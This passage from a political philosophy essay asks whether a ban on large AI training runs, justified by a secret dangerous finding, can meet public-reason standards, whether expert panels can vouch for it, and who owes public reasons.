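Vallier and Gerald Gaus start from the idea that people can disagree as reasonably about standards as about conclusions. One citizen may think that careful interpretation of the Bible is a good way to reason, while another thinks sacred texts are too indeterminate for that. In a passage quoted on the religion blog The Immanent Frame, Gaus and Vallier say that public justification depends on whether a reason lies within the bounds of reasonable pluralism and how it fits with the other reasons there. They say it doesn't require sorting reasons into secular and religious, or public and private.

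Vallier also argues that a demand for common standards either misses its target or fails to respect citizens' integrity and diversity, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Liberal Politics and Public Faith Beyond Separation*. It misses its target because natural theology, which tries to prove God's existence without revelation, would pass. Badano and Bonotti answer that many people, including followers of Kant, accept conceptual analysis but deny that it can establish anything about the supernatural. So they add the condition that citizens must agree on where a standard applies as well as on the standard itself.

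A fourth proposal, convergence accessibility, comes from Kugelberg's *Civic equality as a democratic basis for public reason* (2021). On this view, a reason is public if it is justified for every citizen by standards that he or she holds, whether or not anyone else holds them. In Kugelberg's example, which concerns assisted dying, Anna can evaluate the reason "we should care for the vulnerable" through her egalitarian politics and Beatrice through her reading of the Bible, though they draw opposite conclusions from it. Clare's reason, that God commands us to care for the vulnerable, is accessible to Beatrice but not to Anna, who doesn't share the faith.

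Kugelberg concedes that his standard and ordinary accessibility would often allow the same reasons. He defends his standard as a requirement of civic equality, which concerns how the state treats its citizens, not how they treat each other. When the state justifies a law by reasons that some citizens cannot properly engage with, it fails to treat them as equals.

### The training ban under each standard

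Suppose the reason for the ban is the finding itself. Under shareability, each citizen would have to accept the finding as a reason of her own, but the sponsors haven't given her anything to accept.

The withheld finding comes closer to passing the accessibility test, but still fails it. Citizens share the rules of science and agree that these apply to experiments on computers, so the finding meets Badano and Bonotti's conditions about standards. But citizens must also be able to see that the sponsors applied the rules without gross error, and they can't look for an overlooked counterexample in an experiment nobody has described to them. Vallier (2011), in *Against Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*, summarises accessibility as the demand that reasons be open to criticism and that reasonable people be able to evaluate them, and the withheld finding meets neither condition.

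Kugelberg's standard doesn't help when the argument is withheld. Anna already has her egalitarianism to judge it by, and Beatrice has her Bible, but neither can see the argument.

Intelligibility is harder to judge. A citizen who trusts the sponsors may believe that they reasoned well by their own standards without knowing what they found, but then she is judging the sponsors rather than their reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that others should in some sense be able to consider an intelligible reason as a reason at least for the person who holds it, which suggests that they need to know what it is. The requirement also covers every member of the public, including people who don't trust the sponsors.

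The sponsors could instead appeal to attestation, but that would be a different reason for the ban, and it may be much weaker than the finding.

Convergence theories, such as Gaus and Vallier's, offer the sponsors another defense, because they let citizens support the same law for different reasons. *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* defends this position and concedes that it is still a minority view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares convergence to trade. If two people swap apples for bananas, each has a reason to prefer the result, and neither needs to know the other's. Likewise, a legislator could keep her reasons for supporting the ban secret if everyone else had a sufficient reason of their own. Somebody who thinks it is wrong to build artificial minds may have one. The company with the shelved project probably doesn't, and because the case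 for the ban depends on the withheld finding, the public evidence doesn't give it one.

Intelligible reasons can also count against a law. Badano and Bonotti mention Christopher Eberle's complaint that merely intelligible objections would then defeat most laws. The company's objection is intelligible because it will lose two years of work to the ban and nobody will show it the reason for the delay. So the ban may be least likely to pass under the theory with the loosest rule about which reasons count.

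The table compares the withheld finding with the same finding after publication and with a legislator's report that God told her to stop large training runs. A reason that passes may count towards justifying the ban but may be too weak to justify it.

| Standard | Revelation, fully reported | Finding, withheld | Finding, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareability | Fails | Fails | Passes only if all citizens would accept it as a reason, which is unlikely while experts disagree |
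| Accessibility | Fails, because citizens don't share the standards | Fails, because citizens can't check for gross error | Passes if it contains no gross error |
| Convergence accessibility | Fails for anyone outside the faith | Fails, because citizens have nothing to evaluate | Passes if each citizen's own standards support it |
| Intelligibility | Passes if it is justified by the legislator's own standards | Fails, unless everyone trusts the sponsors' reasoning | Passes if it is justified by the sponsors' own standards |

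### Inaccessible in kind or withheld in fact

Writers on public reason argue mostly about religion, so they have mostly discussed reasons like the one in the table's revelation column. A revelation is inaccessible by nature, because an outsider who hears all of it still can't check it by standards she accepts. The finding is inaccessible only because the sponsors withhold it. If they let her see it, she could check it or ask a scientist to.

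This may make the finding seem no less accessible than difficult science. Few people can follow a climate model, yet Badano and Bonotti still count climate science as accessible. They use Eberle's distinction between what is actually accessible to people and what is accessible in principle. A lawyer or history teacher who had studied climate science instead might never have made a discovery, but she could have learned to judge whether others were applying its methods properly.

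However, Badano and Bonotti accept Vallier's limit on this sort of reasoning. We can't credit people with reasons based on information they could not possibly collect. Einstein's physics gave Newton no reasons, but it can give reasons to a lawyer today, who only has to learn it, not discover it.

Badano and Bonotti don't discuss secrets, but by their argument the citizen under the ban seems to be in Newton's position. The laboratory that made the finding decides whom to admit, and it couldn't admit everyone and still have a secret, so a defender of the ban can't simply reply that she could have joined. Learning climate science is different, because one person's learning it doesn't stop anyone else from doing so. She might try to reproduce the finding herself, but if it came from a training run above the size limit, the ban forbids the experiment she would need to find out whether the ban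 is justified.

Withholding an argument is still, in some ways, a less serious failing than appealing to revelation. The sponsors don't ask anyone to live under another person's religion or to reason by standards she rejects. They could also fix the problem by disclosing the finding, whereas an outsider would have to convert before she could accept the revelation. Anyone who values public reason mainly because it protects against sectarian rule should find a law based on a secret experiment much less objectionable than one based on prophecy.

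But in the meantime, a citizen can do less about a secret finding than about a revelation. A legislator who cites a revelation has given her the whole argument. She can deny that this God exists, as Anna could to Clare, or grant the faith and argue that it doesn't support the law, as Beatrice does. Other voters can hear both sides and decide. A citizen facing a withheld finding doesn't know whether she disagrees with it. She can't even be sure that it is inaccessible only in fact, because she has only the sponsors' word that they are hiding an experiment and not a hunch, or a moral premise that half the country would reject. Somebody has also chosen to keep the finding from her, whereas nobody chose to make revelations uncheckable.

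The finding may be a far better reason than a revelation, but the people it affects are in a worse position while it stays hidden. How bad this is depends largely on how long the secrecy lasts. A few months before publication would probably be a smaller wrong than a law based on prophecy, but permanent secrecy could easily be a larger one.

### If citizens would accept it

The sponsors' best reply is that citizens would accept the finding if they saw it. This relies on the common practice of idealising citizens, which means imagining them as better informed and better at reasoning than they are, so that nobody can block a just law out of obstinacy, laziness or confusion. Fully informed citizens would also know the finding. But Badano and Bonotti, like Kugelberg, prefer moderate idealisation, and Badano and Bonotti give their idealised citizens only information that people could have collected.

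The purpose of idealising also counts against this reply. Theorists idealise to correct for faults in citizens' beliefs and reasoning, but the citizen under the ban has reasoned well. She is ignorant because the sponsors won't tell her their argument, and it seems wrong to let them overcome her objection by imagining that they had told her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports a more general worry from Nicholas Wolterstorff, that if someone's idealised counterpart is too unlike her, she has no reason to care what the counterpart recommends.

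Immanuel Kant's publicity principle seems to offer the sponsors better support, because it deals directly with secrecy. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant held that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if their maxim, the principle on which someone acts, is incompatible with publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) interprets this test as hypothetical, meaning that it depends on how the maxim would fare before an ideal and rational public and doesn't require anyone to publish anything. One of Kant's examples is a large state that plans to annex a small neighbour to make its territory continuous. Announcing this maxim would drive the small states to unite against the large one, and Kant takes that as a sign that the maxim is unjust.

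Because the principle tests maxims and not individual actions, it allows some secrecy. Police can't announce the date of a planned raid on the local mafia, but they can announce that they carry out surprise raids on criminals.

Whether the training ban passes the test depends on how its maxim is worded. The sponsors can't publish "Forbid large training runs because of the following finding" without spreading the danger, but they can publish "Forbid dangerous activities on evidence that would itself be dangerous to publish", and they have more or less done so already. The philosopher David Luban noticed that a maxim usually has a better chance of passing when it is worded more generally. Kant doesn't say how general a maxim should be, so the sponsors can choose a wording that passes.

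It is also unclear why a policy must be unjust if publicity would frustrate it. Luban suggests that this is a sign of injustice only when people would frustrate the policy at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. This makes the test more sensible when applied to the ban. Publication would reveal a serious problem with the ban if citizens would see that the finding was weak and repeal the law, but not if the ban would be frustrated because criminals would copy the experiment. Only someone who has read the finding can tell which would happen.

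Passing Kant's test doesn't prove that a maxim is just, because the test can only rule maxims out and some unjust ones pass. Kant says that a ruler with irresistible power may announce that he will punish rebellion with death, because the announcement doesn't weaken him. By the same reasoning, a sufficiently powerful state could announce that it bans things for reasons it won't disclose.

Rawls demands more. He wants a society's basic institutions to be just and everyone to recognise that they are. Citizens must actually be able to get the facts they need to know what justice requires of them, rather than merely being able to work it out if they had those facts. They should also be able to find out, at least roughly, how far other people are complying.

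Rawls imposes these conditions on principles of justice, so applying them to a single statute is a stretch. The ban might meet some of them. A company knows exactly how large a run it may start, and it could learn from published inspections whether its rivals obey. But nobody outside the sponsors' circle can recognise that the ban is just. On one standard argument for public reason, this matters because citizens have a weighty interest in political autonomy, which requires them to understand and endorse the justification of the rules they live under. They can't do that while the finding is secret, even if they would endorse the ban's justification as soon as they read it.

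The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that justice is often possible without so much publicity. His example is wartime Britain, where people accepted a duty to sacrifice their fair share although nobody could say exactly how much that was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on publicity suggests in reply that less publicity may be needed when the benefits are much larger than the sacrifices, and that more is needed as the sacrifices grow relative to the benefits.

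The sponsors can't use that reply to justify withholding the finding. They could say that preventing a disaster is worth far more than two years of delay, so publicity matters less here, but the finding is supposed to be the evidence for the size of that benefit. People in wartime Britain, by contrast, could see for themselves that there was a war.

A hypothetical test also gives little assurance to anyone who can't run it. Two training bans could have identical wording, with one based on a sound finding and the other on an experiment with a programming error that nobody caught. Only the first ban passes the test. Yet companies face the same fines under both, and they hear the same sincere promise, which they can't check, that they would agree if they knew what the sponsors know. The test may still describe a real difference between the bans, and it may be useful to conscientious sponsors,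 who can ask themselves whether their evidence would hold up if it were published.

One could answer, with Brinkmann, that a law can be legitimate even if ordinary people have no way of knowing that it is. Assurance would then be desirable for citizens, but not necessary for legitimacy. Defenders of convergence can't easily say this. Billingham argues in *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification* that they face a dilemma. If they let the state impose laws that some citizens don't believe to be publicly justified, they permit the moral authoritarianism that their theory is meant to avoid. If they don't, few or no laws will pass.

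Most laws face this problem because somebody always disagrees about the reasons. But the company under the training ban has a stronger complaint than most dissenters, because it could think carefully about everything the sponsors have disclosed and still have no grounds for believing the ban is justified. If the sponsors won't release the finding, they have to give the company other evidence it can assess.

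## Can experts who have seen the evidence vouch for it?

Suppose the sponsors show the finding to a panel of scientists, who attest in a public report that it supports the two-year training ban. The sponsors can then cite that report to the company and keep the finding itself secret.

When experts vouch for secret evidence, citizens still can't judge whether the experiment was sound, but they may be able to judge whether these particular experts would call it sound if it wasn't.

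### Whether an attestation is accessible

The withheld finding fails the accessibility standard because citizens can't check it for gross error. The attestation does better because citizens know what the panel said and who sits on it, and they share rough standards for believing witnesses, which they already use to judge doctors and accountants. They could also catch a gross error in the appeal to the panel, such as every member working for a rival of the company the ban hurts most.

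A dispute about religious testimony helps explain when experts can vouch for evidence that others haven't seen. Vallier argues that the testimony of the Bible or the Pope is accessible because natural theology offers arguments that such sources are reliable. Badano and Bonotti answer that the testimony adds nothing to those arguments, which they consider inaccessible. On this reasoning, testimony is only as accessible as the case for trusting the witness. The case for trusting a panel of experts can rest on ordinary facts about its members and methods, without mentioning the content of its finding.

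So an attestation can be a public reason. But it can only be as convincing as the panel is reliable, while the finding itself might convince any competent reader that the danger is real.

### The expert problem

Philosophers took up a similar question during the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments restricted people's movements based partly on models that few citizens could understand. Reid (2024), in *Does public justification face an 'expert problem'?*, argues that theories of public justification handle such cases badly. He borrows the philosopher S. Donahue's example of a state that defends a law by saying computer models show it will improve environmental health. Most citizens can do little more than accept that the models show this and repeat it.

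If a fact can justify a law only when everyone can assess it personally, this law fails, and so does a lot of ordinary policy, including the parts of American health insurance regulation that rest on mathematical modelling. If the agreement of experts is enough, then citizens who doubt the fact count as unreasonable, even though they may have had no realistic chance of understanding it. Reid thinks existing theories tend either to require fairly uncritical deference to experts or to treat so much disagreement as reasonable that they admit almost any factual claim. Most people want something in between, where experts guide policy without leading it, and Reid complains that the theories don't show how to achieve this.

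One way to try is to give science a special status, as Rawls did when he allowed citizens to appeal to uncontroversial science. Karin Jønch-Clausen and Klemens Kappel call his rule the Scientific Standard Stricture. In *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason* (2016), they examine various justifications that Rawls's framework might supply for it and conclude that none is viable. Anyone who defends the training ban by saying "it's science" therefore still has to explain why a dissenter should accept that.

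Kappel later defended science as public reason himself, in *Science as Public Reason and the Controversiality Objection* (2021). In the formulation Reid quotes, a factual claim belongs to public reason if and only if the experts in the relevant well-functioning scientific institutions agree on it. Kappel calls his defence dogmatic. He argues that we have to defer to somebody and should choose the most reliable sources we have, which on many questions are scientific institutions.

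The secret finding fails Kappel's test because most of the relevant experts have never seen it and so can't agree on it. Nobody outside the sponsors' panel can test the finding, even if the sponsors call the panel a small scientific institution.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson suggests that laypeople assess the experts instead of the science. She thinks an ordinary person with an internet connection can check the experts' credentials, honesty and sense of responsibility, and how far they agree with one another. Reid finds these criteria sensible as a rule of thumb, but doubts they can justify coercion without more detail. He also thinks they worked poorly in the pandemic, because experts disagreed and the evidence kept changing, so people had to rely heavily on credentials. He considers adding that laypeople should question experts directly and guard against their own overconfidence.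 Both additions seem reasonable to him, but he worries that requiring all this would exclude many people who reason quite well.

### When outside experts can't check either

Reid notes that people can become experts by acquiring skills or by getting information that others lack, such as classified briefings. The modellers' advantage in the pandemic was largely skill. An epidemiologist abroad could read a published model, rerun it and criticise it. Citizens who understood none of the mathematics could still see whether anyone criticised the models and how the modellers responded.

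The panel that vouches for the training ban also has evidence that citizens can't see, and the outside experts who would normally check the panel's work for them can't see it either. This secrecy weakens some of Anderson's criteria more than others. Citizens can still look up the members' credentials and ask whether they have been honest before, but no outsider can compare this report with the evidence to see whether they were careful this time. Expert agreement loses most of its value because the thousands of researchers who might have disagreed can't examine the evidence.

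Even agreement within the panel can mislead. If five members read the same laboratory report, a mistake in the original experiment may mislead them all, and their agreement is then little better evidence than one member's opinion. Members who repeated the experiment would provide much better evidence, but repeating it could be dangerous. Badano and Bonotti also mention that scientists often play down their disagreements when they address the public. Outsiders can normally correct for this by reading the journals, but not when the research is secret.

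Questioning the panel directly would help somewhat. A citizen could ask how long it spent on the review and whether anyone dissented. But the panel would probably have to refuse to tell her what made the experiment convincing.

### How much a confirmation is worth

How much citizens should believe the panel depends heavily on how often it makes mistakes. Suppose a citizen starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, and the panel confirms 90% of real dangers but also 30% of false alarms. In 1,000 such cases, the panel would confirm 180 of the 200 real dangers and 240 of the 800 false alarms. Only 180 of its 420 confirmations would be correct, so after hearing one she should raise her estimate to 43% but still think the danger is probably not real.

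A stricter panel might confirm only 5% of false alarms, or 40 of 800. The share of its confirmations that are correct would then rise to 82% (180 of 220).

In general, if *f* is the share of false alarms that the panel confirms, the probability after a confirmation is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + *f* × 0.8)

The two panels could publish identical reports, signed by equally eminent people, so she can't tell from the report alone which number to believe. If she thought the two panels equally likely before reading the report, her estimate should now be 56%. This is closer to 43% than to 82% because the lax panel confirms more often, so a confirmation is more likely to have come from it.

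The people who choose and supervise the panel also affect *f*. Suppose the sponsors can consult five strict panels in private and publicise any confirmation they get. If the panels' mistakes are independent, at least one panel will confirm about 23% of false alarms, and a publicised confirmation will justify only about a 52% probability that the alarm is real. Citizens would be misled even if every panel member were honest and careful. A company that can edit or suppress an evaluator's report creates a similar problem.

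The best evidence about *f* would be a record of earlier confirmations and how they turned out. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons that already apply to them. Under this theory, people don't have to understand the authority's reasoning, but they do have to be able to assess its track record. Rost fears that people could not do this for a superintelligent AI in government, because its abilities would be so far beyond theirs. With a panel of human scientists, the main obstacle is missing information, which somebody could release later.

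Restrictions make such a record hard to score. If the state bans large training runs after a confirmation and no disaster follows, citizens can't tell whether the ban prevented one or there was never a danger. A ban therefore tends to hide false alarms, which are the mistakes citizens most need to count. The panel's organisers could get some evidence by including test findings they know to be flawed, without telling the panel, or by publishing old findings once defences exist. This would give only a rough estimate of *f*, but it could be enough to distinguish 5% from 30%.

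Citizens may also start from different probabilities. After hearing from the strict panel, someone who starts at 20% should reach 82%, but someone who starts at 2% should reach only 27%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same report, so an honest attestation may not bring people to agreement.

The sensible position is to estimate *f* from evidence. Deferring uncritically to the panel amounts to assuming that *f* is zero, and letting everyone dismiss the panel allows them to pick any value they like. But an estimate does not solve the expert problem, because theories of public justification still need a standard for which estimates are reasonable.

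### Deferring on facts and deferring on values

Even an accurate panel might weigh the considerations differently from the citizens who rely on it. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont distinguishes several ways in which deference can be blind. It is informationally blind if a person knows nothing about the issue. It is reflectively blind if she has no reason to defer to the particular agent she defers to. It is politically blind if she has no reason to expect that the agent's decisions will match those she would make herself if she had the relevant information and followed her own interests, values and policy objectives. For example, a voter who chooses between candidates by tossing a coin defers in a politically blind way.

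Lafont mainly objects to politically blind deference. She thinks citizens can govern themselves while knowing nothing about the technical side of a decision, provided they have some reason to think the decision-makers share their priorities. Her view leaves plenty of room for experts to vouch for evidence the public can't see. *Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy*, a reply to her work, goes a little further and denies that deference to technical expertise is blind, because people can give reasons for it.

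Lafont, however, doesn't think it is enough to have a reason to expect correct decisions. The political theorist Robert Goodin had suggested that citizens who value correctness above all might govern themselves by deferring to whichever procedure is most likely to get the right answer. Lafont replies that people can't make a decision their own without knowing why it is correct. Suppose a majority approves of editing the genes of human embryos. The practice might be permissible because it is harmless, because its benefits outweigh its risks, or because utilitarianism is true, and each reason would commit a person to different views about other policies.

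This seems too demanding for plain facts. People can accept that a bridge is unsafe, and stop driving over it, without knowing which part is cracked. But Lafont's argument is stronger against the panel's announcement, because "the finding supports the ban" contains two claims. The first is factual, perhaps that training runs above the limit would probably produce a system with some dangerous ability. The second is that this danger is serious and likely enough to justify a two-year ban.

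Experts can attest to the first claim, but they have no special standing to settle the second. Lafont's *A militant defence of democracy* (2020) uses the pandemic to make a similar distinction. Doctors and economists could describe the choices that scarce medical resources would force on a country, but citizens had to decide which economic risks were worth taking to save lives. Reid reports the charge that the British government took questions about who should bear the burdens out of politics by claiming to be "following the science". Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls the underlying mistake, inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge, the "expert/boss fallacy".

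Suppose everyone accepts that the strict panel has raised the probability that the danger is real to 82%. A citizen who would accept the ban at 40% will support it, and one who wants 90% will oppose it, even though they agree on everything the panel is competent to judge. The first citizen would also support the ban if the lax panel had confirmed the danger instead, so improving the panel would not change her view.

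Experts who write about catastrophe often decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommends slow and careful development until existential risk is negligible, for example under 0.001% per century. That number may be sensible, but no experiment could produce it. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* makes a similar judgment about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, arguing that a risk as high as one proposed upper bound would be unacceptable even given the benefits of the research. It concedes that stricter criteria might delay or prevent some interesting experiments. Physicists can calculate the bound, but they tend to value experiments more than other people do, which is a reason not to let them choose the acceptable risk alone.

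We might not have to choose between sets of values if a policy looks good on nearly any plausible one. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attempts something like this by examining how much existential risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid the risk. It finds that, under a wide variety of assumptions, reducing the risk is worth paying for even when the risk is low. That is a good argument for spending more on AI safety, but it doesn't show that a particular two-year ban is worthwhile, and economists still chose what the planner cares about.

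Facts and values are also hard to separate cleanly. Badano (2025), in *Public Reason, Values in Science, and the Shifting Boundaries*, starts from an emerging consensus among philosophers of science that value judgements cannot be removed from scientific inquiry. He argues that scientists who advise policy makers therefore have a moral duty to follow public reason. Smith (2024), in *Science Policy Advising and Political Legitimacy*, similarly argues that both the factual claims in scientific advice and the values behind it must meet the criteria for public reasons.

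The panel makes such a value judgement when it decides how much evidence to demand before it confirms a danger. Members who worry more about missing a real danger will accept less evidence and confirm more false alarms. So *f* reflects both the panel's competence and which mistake its members fear more. The members could at least state which mistake they tried harder to avoid.

Secrecy makes it harder for citizens to judge whether a danger justifies the ban. They need to know roughly how many people it threatens, how soon, and whether a milder rule would be enough. If the sponsors say only that the danger is "serious", the panel makes that value judgement for them. This may be unavoidable if even a summary of the finding would help someone reproduce it. But then citizens who defer to the panel are trusting its political judgement blindly, unless they have some reason to think its members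 weigh risks as they would.

The panel's membership could supply that reason. Lafont discusses minipublics, small groups of randomly selected citizens who study an issue and make a recommendation. She argues that people outside the group have no more reason to assume that its majority shares their values than that its minority does. This criticism is much weaker if the group is unanimous. So the training ban's sponsors should include a prominent opponent of AI restrictions on the panel. If that opponent read the finding and endorsed the ban, citizens who share her priorities would have some reason to think they would have endorsed it too.

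Some evidence suggests that people think this way. Lafont describes a study by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien in which people accepted a citizens' assembly's decision more readily when they saw its members as similar to themselves, whether or not they liked the outcome. They also wanted the assembly to include members from the opposing camp. But Lafont points out that people's perceptions of legitimacy can't settle whether it is legitimate to make them defer.

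### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp criticise existential risk studies, the field that investigates threats to humanity's survival and future. In the 2024 version of the paper, they say that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. This approach defines existential risk as the loss of very large quantities of value, and takes its idea of value from utilitarianism, transhumanism (which hopes to use technology to overcome human limits) and longtermism (which gives great weight to the far future). Cremer and Kemp argue that most people don't hold these values, so the field is undemocratic when it speaks for humanity. They add that the approach suits elites who are themselves contributing to the risk.

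If this is right, experts can make a contested value judgement before they weigh any evidence, by deciding what to call an existential risk. Suppose the panel attests that large training runs pose an existential risk. Its members might mean that humanity could miss the chance to settle other galaxies, while citizens reading the report think they mean that everyone might die. The panel's statement could be sincere, and even true by its own definition, and still win support for the ban that a clearer statement would not have won.

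A defender of the experts can reply that people don't have to be longtermists to object to being killed. People with very different values want to avoid extinction. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that even techno-utopians who believe humanity loses a galaxy with each year of delay should be cautious, because extinction could mean losing the whole cosmos. This reply is convincing if the finding concerns mass death and the panel says so. But it doesn't show how much delay people should accept to make mass death slightly less likely, and people's values differ much more on that question than on whether to avoid extinction.

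Another answer is that Cremer and Kemp have criticised a field, not every scientist who might examine a finding. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers can check an experiment without having a view on the far future. The criticism also doesn't require anyone to ignore experts. *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, a letter about climate change by Kemp, Xu and colleagues, recommends feeding assessments of catastrophic risk into "open deliberative democratic methods". That is easier with climate science, because citizens can read the assessments, whereas a secret finding could enter an open deliberation only if someone vouched for it.

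Cremer and Kemp also warn about the dangers of exceptional actions taken to prevent catastrophe, and a ban on secret grounds looks like such an action. Its supporters can fairly answer that allowing large training runs isn't especially democratic either, because if the finding is correct, a company that starts one exposes everyone to a danger that its managers chose to accept. This makes it harder to treat allowing such runs as the neutral default, but it doesn't give the panel authority to choose for everyone else.

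Legislators could make more of that choice in public. Lafont allows experts to set interest rates if citizens have first decided what monetary policy should achieve. Similarly, before anyone convened a panel, a legislature could debate how severe and probable a danger would have to be to trigger a two-year training ban. The panel would then report only whether the finding met that threshold. The company would still have to take the panel's word about the finding, but it could argue openly that the threshold was too low.

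## Who owes public reasons: campaigners, AI companies or the state?

So far "the sponsors" has meant everyone behind the two-year training ban. In practice they would be separate parties with very different powers. A campaign group might demand the ban, a company might lobby for it, legislators would vote for it and a regulator would collect the fines. All of them might rely on the same withheld finding, but only some can make anyone stop a training run, so it would be odd if they all owed the public the same explanation.

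### The duty of civility

Rawls places the duty to give public reasons mainly on people who hold or seek office. His duty of civility requires judges, legislators, chief executives and other government officials to follow public reason on fundamental political questions and to explain their positions to other citizens in its terms. The duty also applies to candidates and their campaign managers, and it is strictest for judges. It covers what all these people say in the public political forum, including court decisions, official statements, campaign speeches and party platforms.

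The background culture, Rawls's term for the culture of civil society, lies outside that forum. It includes churches, universities and clubs. Public reason doesn't apply to them, or to media of any kind. Rawls suspects that some people who seem to reject public reason only want full and open discussion in civil society, which he also wants.

Voters have a lighter version of the duty. Ideally they ask, as if they were legislators, which laws they would find it most reasonable to enact and for what reasons, and they repudiate officials who violate public reason. Rawls insists that this duty is moral, not legal, because a legal duty would conflict with freedom of speech. So nobody could use it to silence a campaign for the training ban, even one that offered no public reasons.

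### A promise to explain later

Rawls softens the duty with what he calls the proviso. People may bring their religious or philosophical doctrines into political debate at any time, provided that "in due course" they give proper political reasons sufficient to support the same positions. He thinks the Abolitionists and the Civil Rights Movement met this condition, however religious their language, because their doctrines supported basic constitutional values. He doesn't settle whether the reasons must come the same day or later, or exactly who must supply them, and says only that people must satisfy the proviso in good faith and will have to work out the details in practice.

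Rawls wrote the proviso for doctrines, not secrets, but the ban's sponsors might try to use it by promising to publish the finding as soon as doing so is safe.

The sponsors are in one way better placed than the people Rawls had in mind. Tyndal repeats the philosopher Robert Audi's doubt about whether, under the proviso, we should believe someone who has no public reasons to offer today but says she will have some later. The sponsors can answer that they already have the reason and are only waiting to release it. But they can't sincerely promise a release date unless a contract or a classification order is the only obstacle, because a real information hazard may never become safe to publish.

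The timing of the public reasons is a harder problem. A legislator who mentions the finding in the first debate and gives public reasons before the vote fairly clearly satisfies the proviso. If she gives them in the third year, the state will have enforced the ban for its full duration on the basis of her promise. Rawls's wording doesn't clearly exclude this, but if officials could give their reasons after the coercion had ended, they could postpone the duty of civility whenever it was inconvenient. He also says that public justification appeals to "ascertainable evidence and facts open to public view", and a promise to reveal a fact later doesn't make it open to public view now.

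However, the proviso requires only reasons that are good enough to support the policy, and these needn't be the reasons that persuaded its supporters. So the sponsors don't strictly have to publish the finding. If independent researchers assembled an adequate case from other evidence while the legislature was still debating, the sponsors could rely on that case and keep the finding secret, because the justification for the policy would no longer depend on it.

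### Private citizens and officials

Tyndal defends citizens who argue from reasons others don't share on the grounds that proposing a law is different from demanding obedience to it. This defence extends to voting. Suppose everyone has reason to accept a law, but one voter supports it on religious grounds. Tyndal finds it strange to tell her that her support doesn't count until she agrees for reasons someone else has approved.

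But Tyndal's argument relies on each citizen's power to defeat a law that she has no sufficient reason to accept. He concedes in a note that there is a stronger case for calling such votes disrespectful where a majority can impose its will, and real legislatures work more like that. The company that must shelve its project can't defeat the ban by showing that it has no reason to accept it. So Tyndal's argument defends campaigners less well in actual politics than in his theory, though a campaigner still coerces nobody.

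Tyndal sets officials aside, but Wong argues in *Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty* that they have stricter obligations, because citizens own political power collectively and officials only hold it in trust for them. He imagines Ada and Ben, who own a grocery store together and take turns buying stock. Ada comes back with several large boxes of ice cream and, when Ben asks why, says she loves chocolate ice cream. Wong thinks she has wronged Ben even if he happens to like what she bought, because she spent the store's money as if it were hers. If she had said that ice cream sells well in the neighbourhood, Ben could have disagreed and still seen that she was acting for both of them.

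Wong is answering critics, chiefly Gaus and Vallier, who defend a looser standard. Under their standard, a Catholic legislator may support welfare because of the Bible if an atheist colleague can see that this reason makes sense for a Catholic. Wong replies that this kind of understanding is how people respect each other in a conversation, but that citizens also own the power a legislator uses, so they can expect the legislator to account for its use in terms they can evaluate.

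Suppose Ada, in the grocery example, says that a supplier told her something in confidence that makes the ice cream a bargain. She may well be acting for the store rather than treating it as her own. If so, she has fulfilled the first duty of Wong's trustees, to act in the common interest, but not the second, to be answerable to the owners. The same is true of legislators who pass the training ban on a sound but secret finding. Ben can't even tell whether Ada is acting for the store, because she could give the same excuse if she just liked ice cream.

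### Each citizen or the community?

Wong's trustee answers to millions of owners, and it matters whether she must answer to each one. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that people who govern others owe explanations mainly to the political community as a whole. He writes about opaque computer systems that governments and companies use to govern people, so applying his argument to a law passed on secret evidence extends it.

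Lazar holds that members of a community must be able to find out whether those who govern them have the right to do so and are governing properly. He imagines a town that deputises 100 litter constables, chosen at random by a computer that keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. Since neither you nor anyone nearby can establish that he is a constable, Lazar thinks the town has failed to give him any authority over you.

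On this account, the community is owed the explanation first because it grants the power. Lazar says that a person subject to a justified decision often has no valid complaint about it, unless someone has infringed her right to due process. Everyone else still has a complaint if the decision-maker lacked authority or ignored the rules. The objection to the training ban takes nearly the opposite view, treating the company with the shelved project as the main victim.

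It also suggests a way to keep the secret. Lazar considers an army that uses AI against its enemies. The army can't explain its decisions to the enemy, but because it acts in the name of the civilians it protects, it must explain them to those civilians' elected representatives in a secure setting. He adds that secrecy does not weaken the demand for an explanation. By analogy, the sponsors of the ban could show the finding to legislators in a closed room, and the community would have received its explanation even though most of its members had heard nothing.

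The analogy is weakest for the company, because its owners and staff are citizens bound by the law, whereas an enemy army is outside the community. Under Lazar's own procedural standards, someone facing an adverse decision should be able to see the evidence and reasons for it and mount a defence. A closed briefing doesn't allow the company to do either.

The deeper disagreement is about what explanations are for. If they exist so that the community can control the people who govern it, representatives can receive them on everyone's behalf, provided they are willing to object. But Charles Larmore thinks each person deserves to have coercion justified to her as a reasoning being, and on that view a representative can't take her place. The principle of public justification in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also requires justification to each person. A closed briefing would do a lot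 to prevent abuse of the training ban, but much less to show respect for the people the ban binds.

### The campaign group, the company, the legislator and the regulator

The campaign group is the easiest case of the four. It belongs to the background culture, so it doesn't breach the duty of civility by calling for the ban based on a finding it won't describe, though it may persuade few people that way. This changes if it runs candidates or writes a party's platform, because it has then entered the public political forum.

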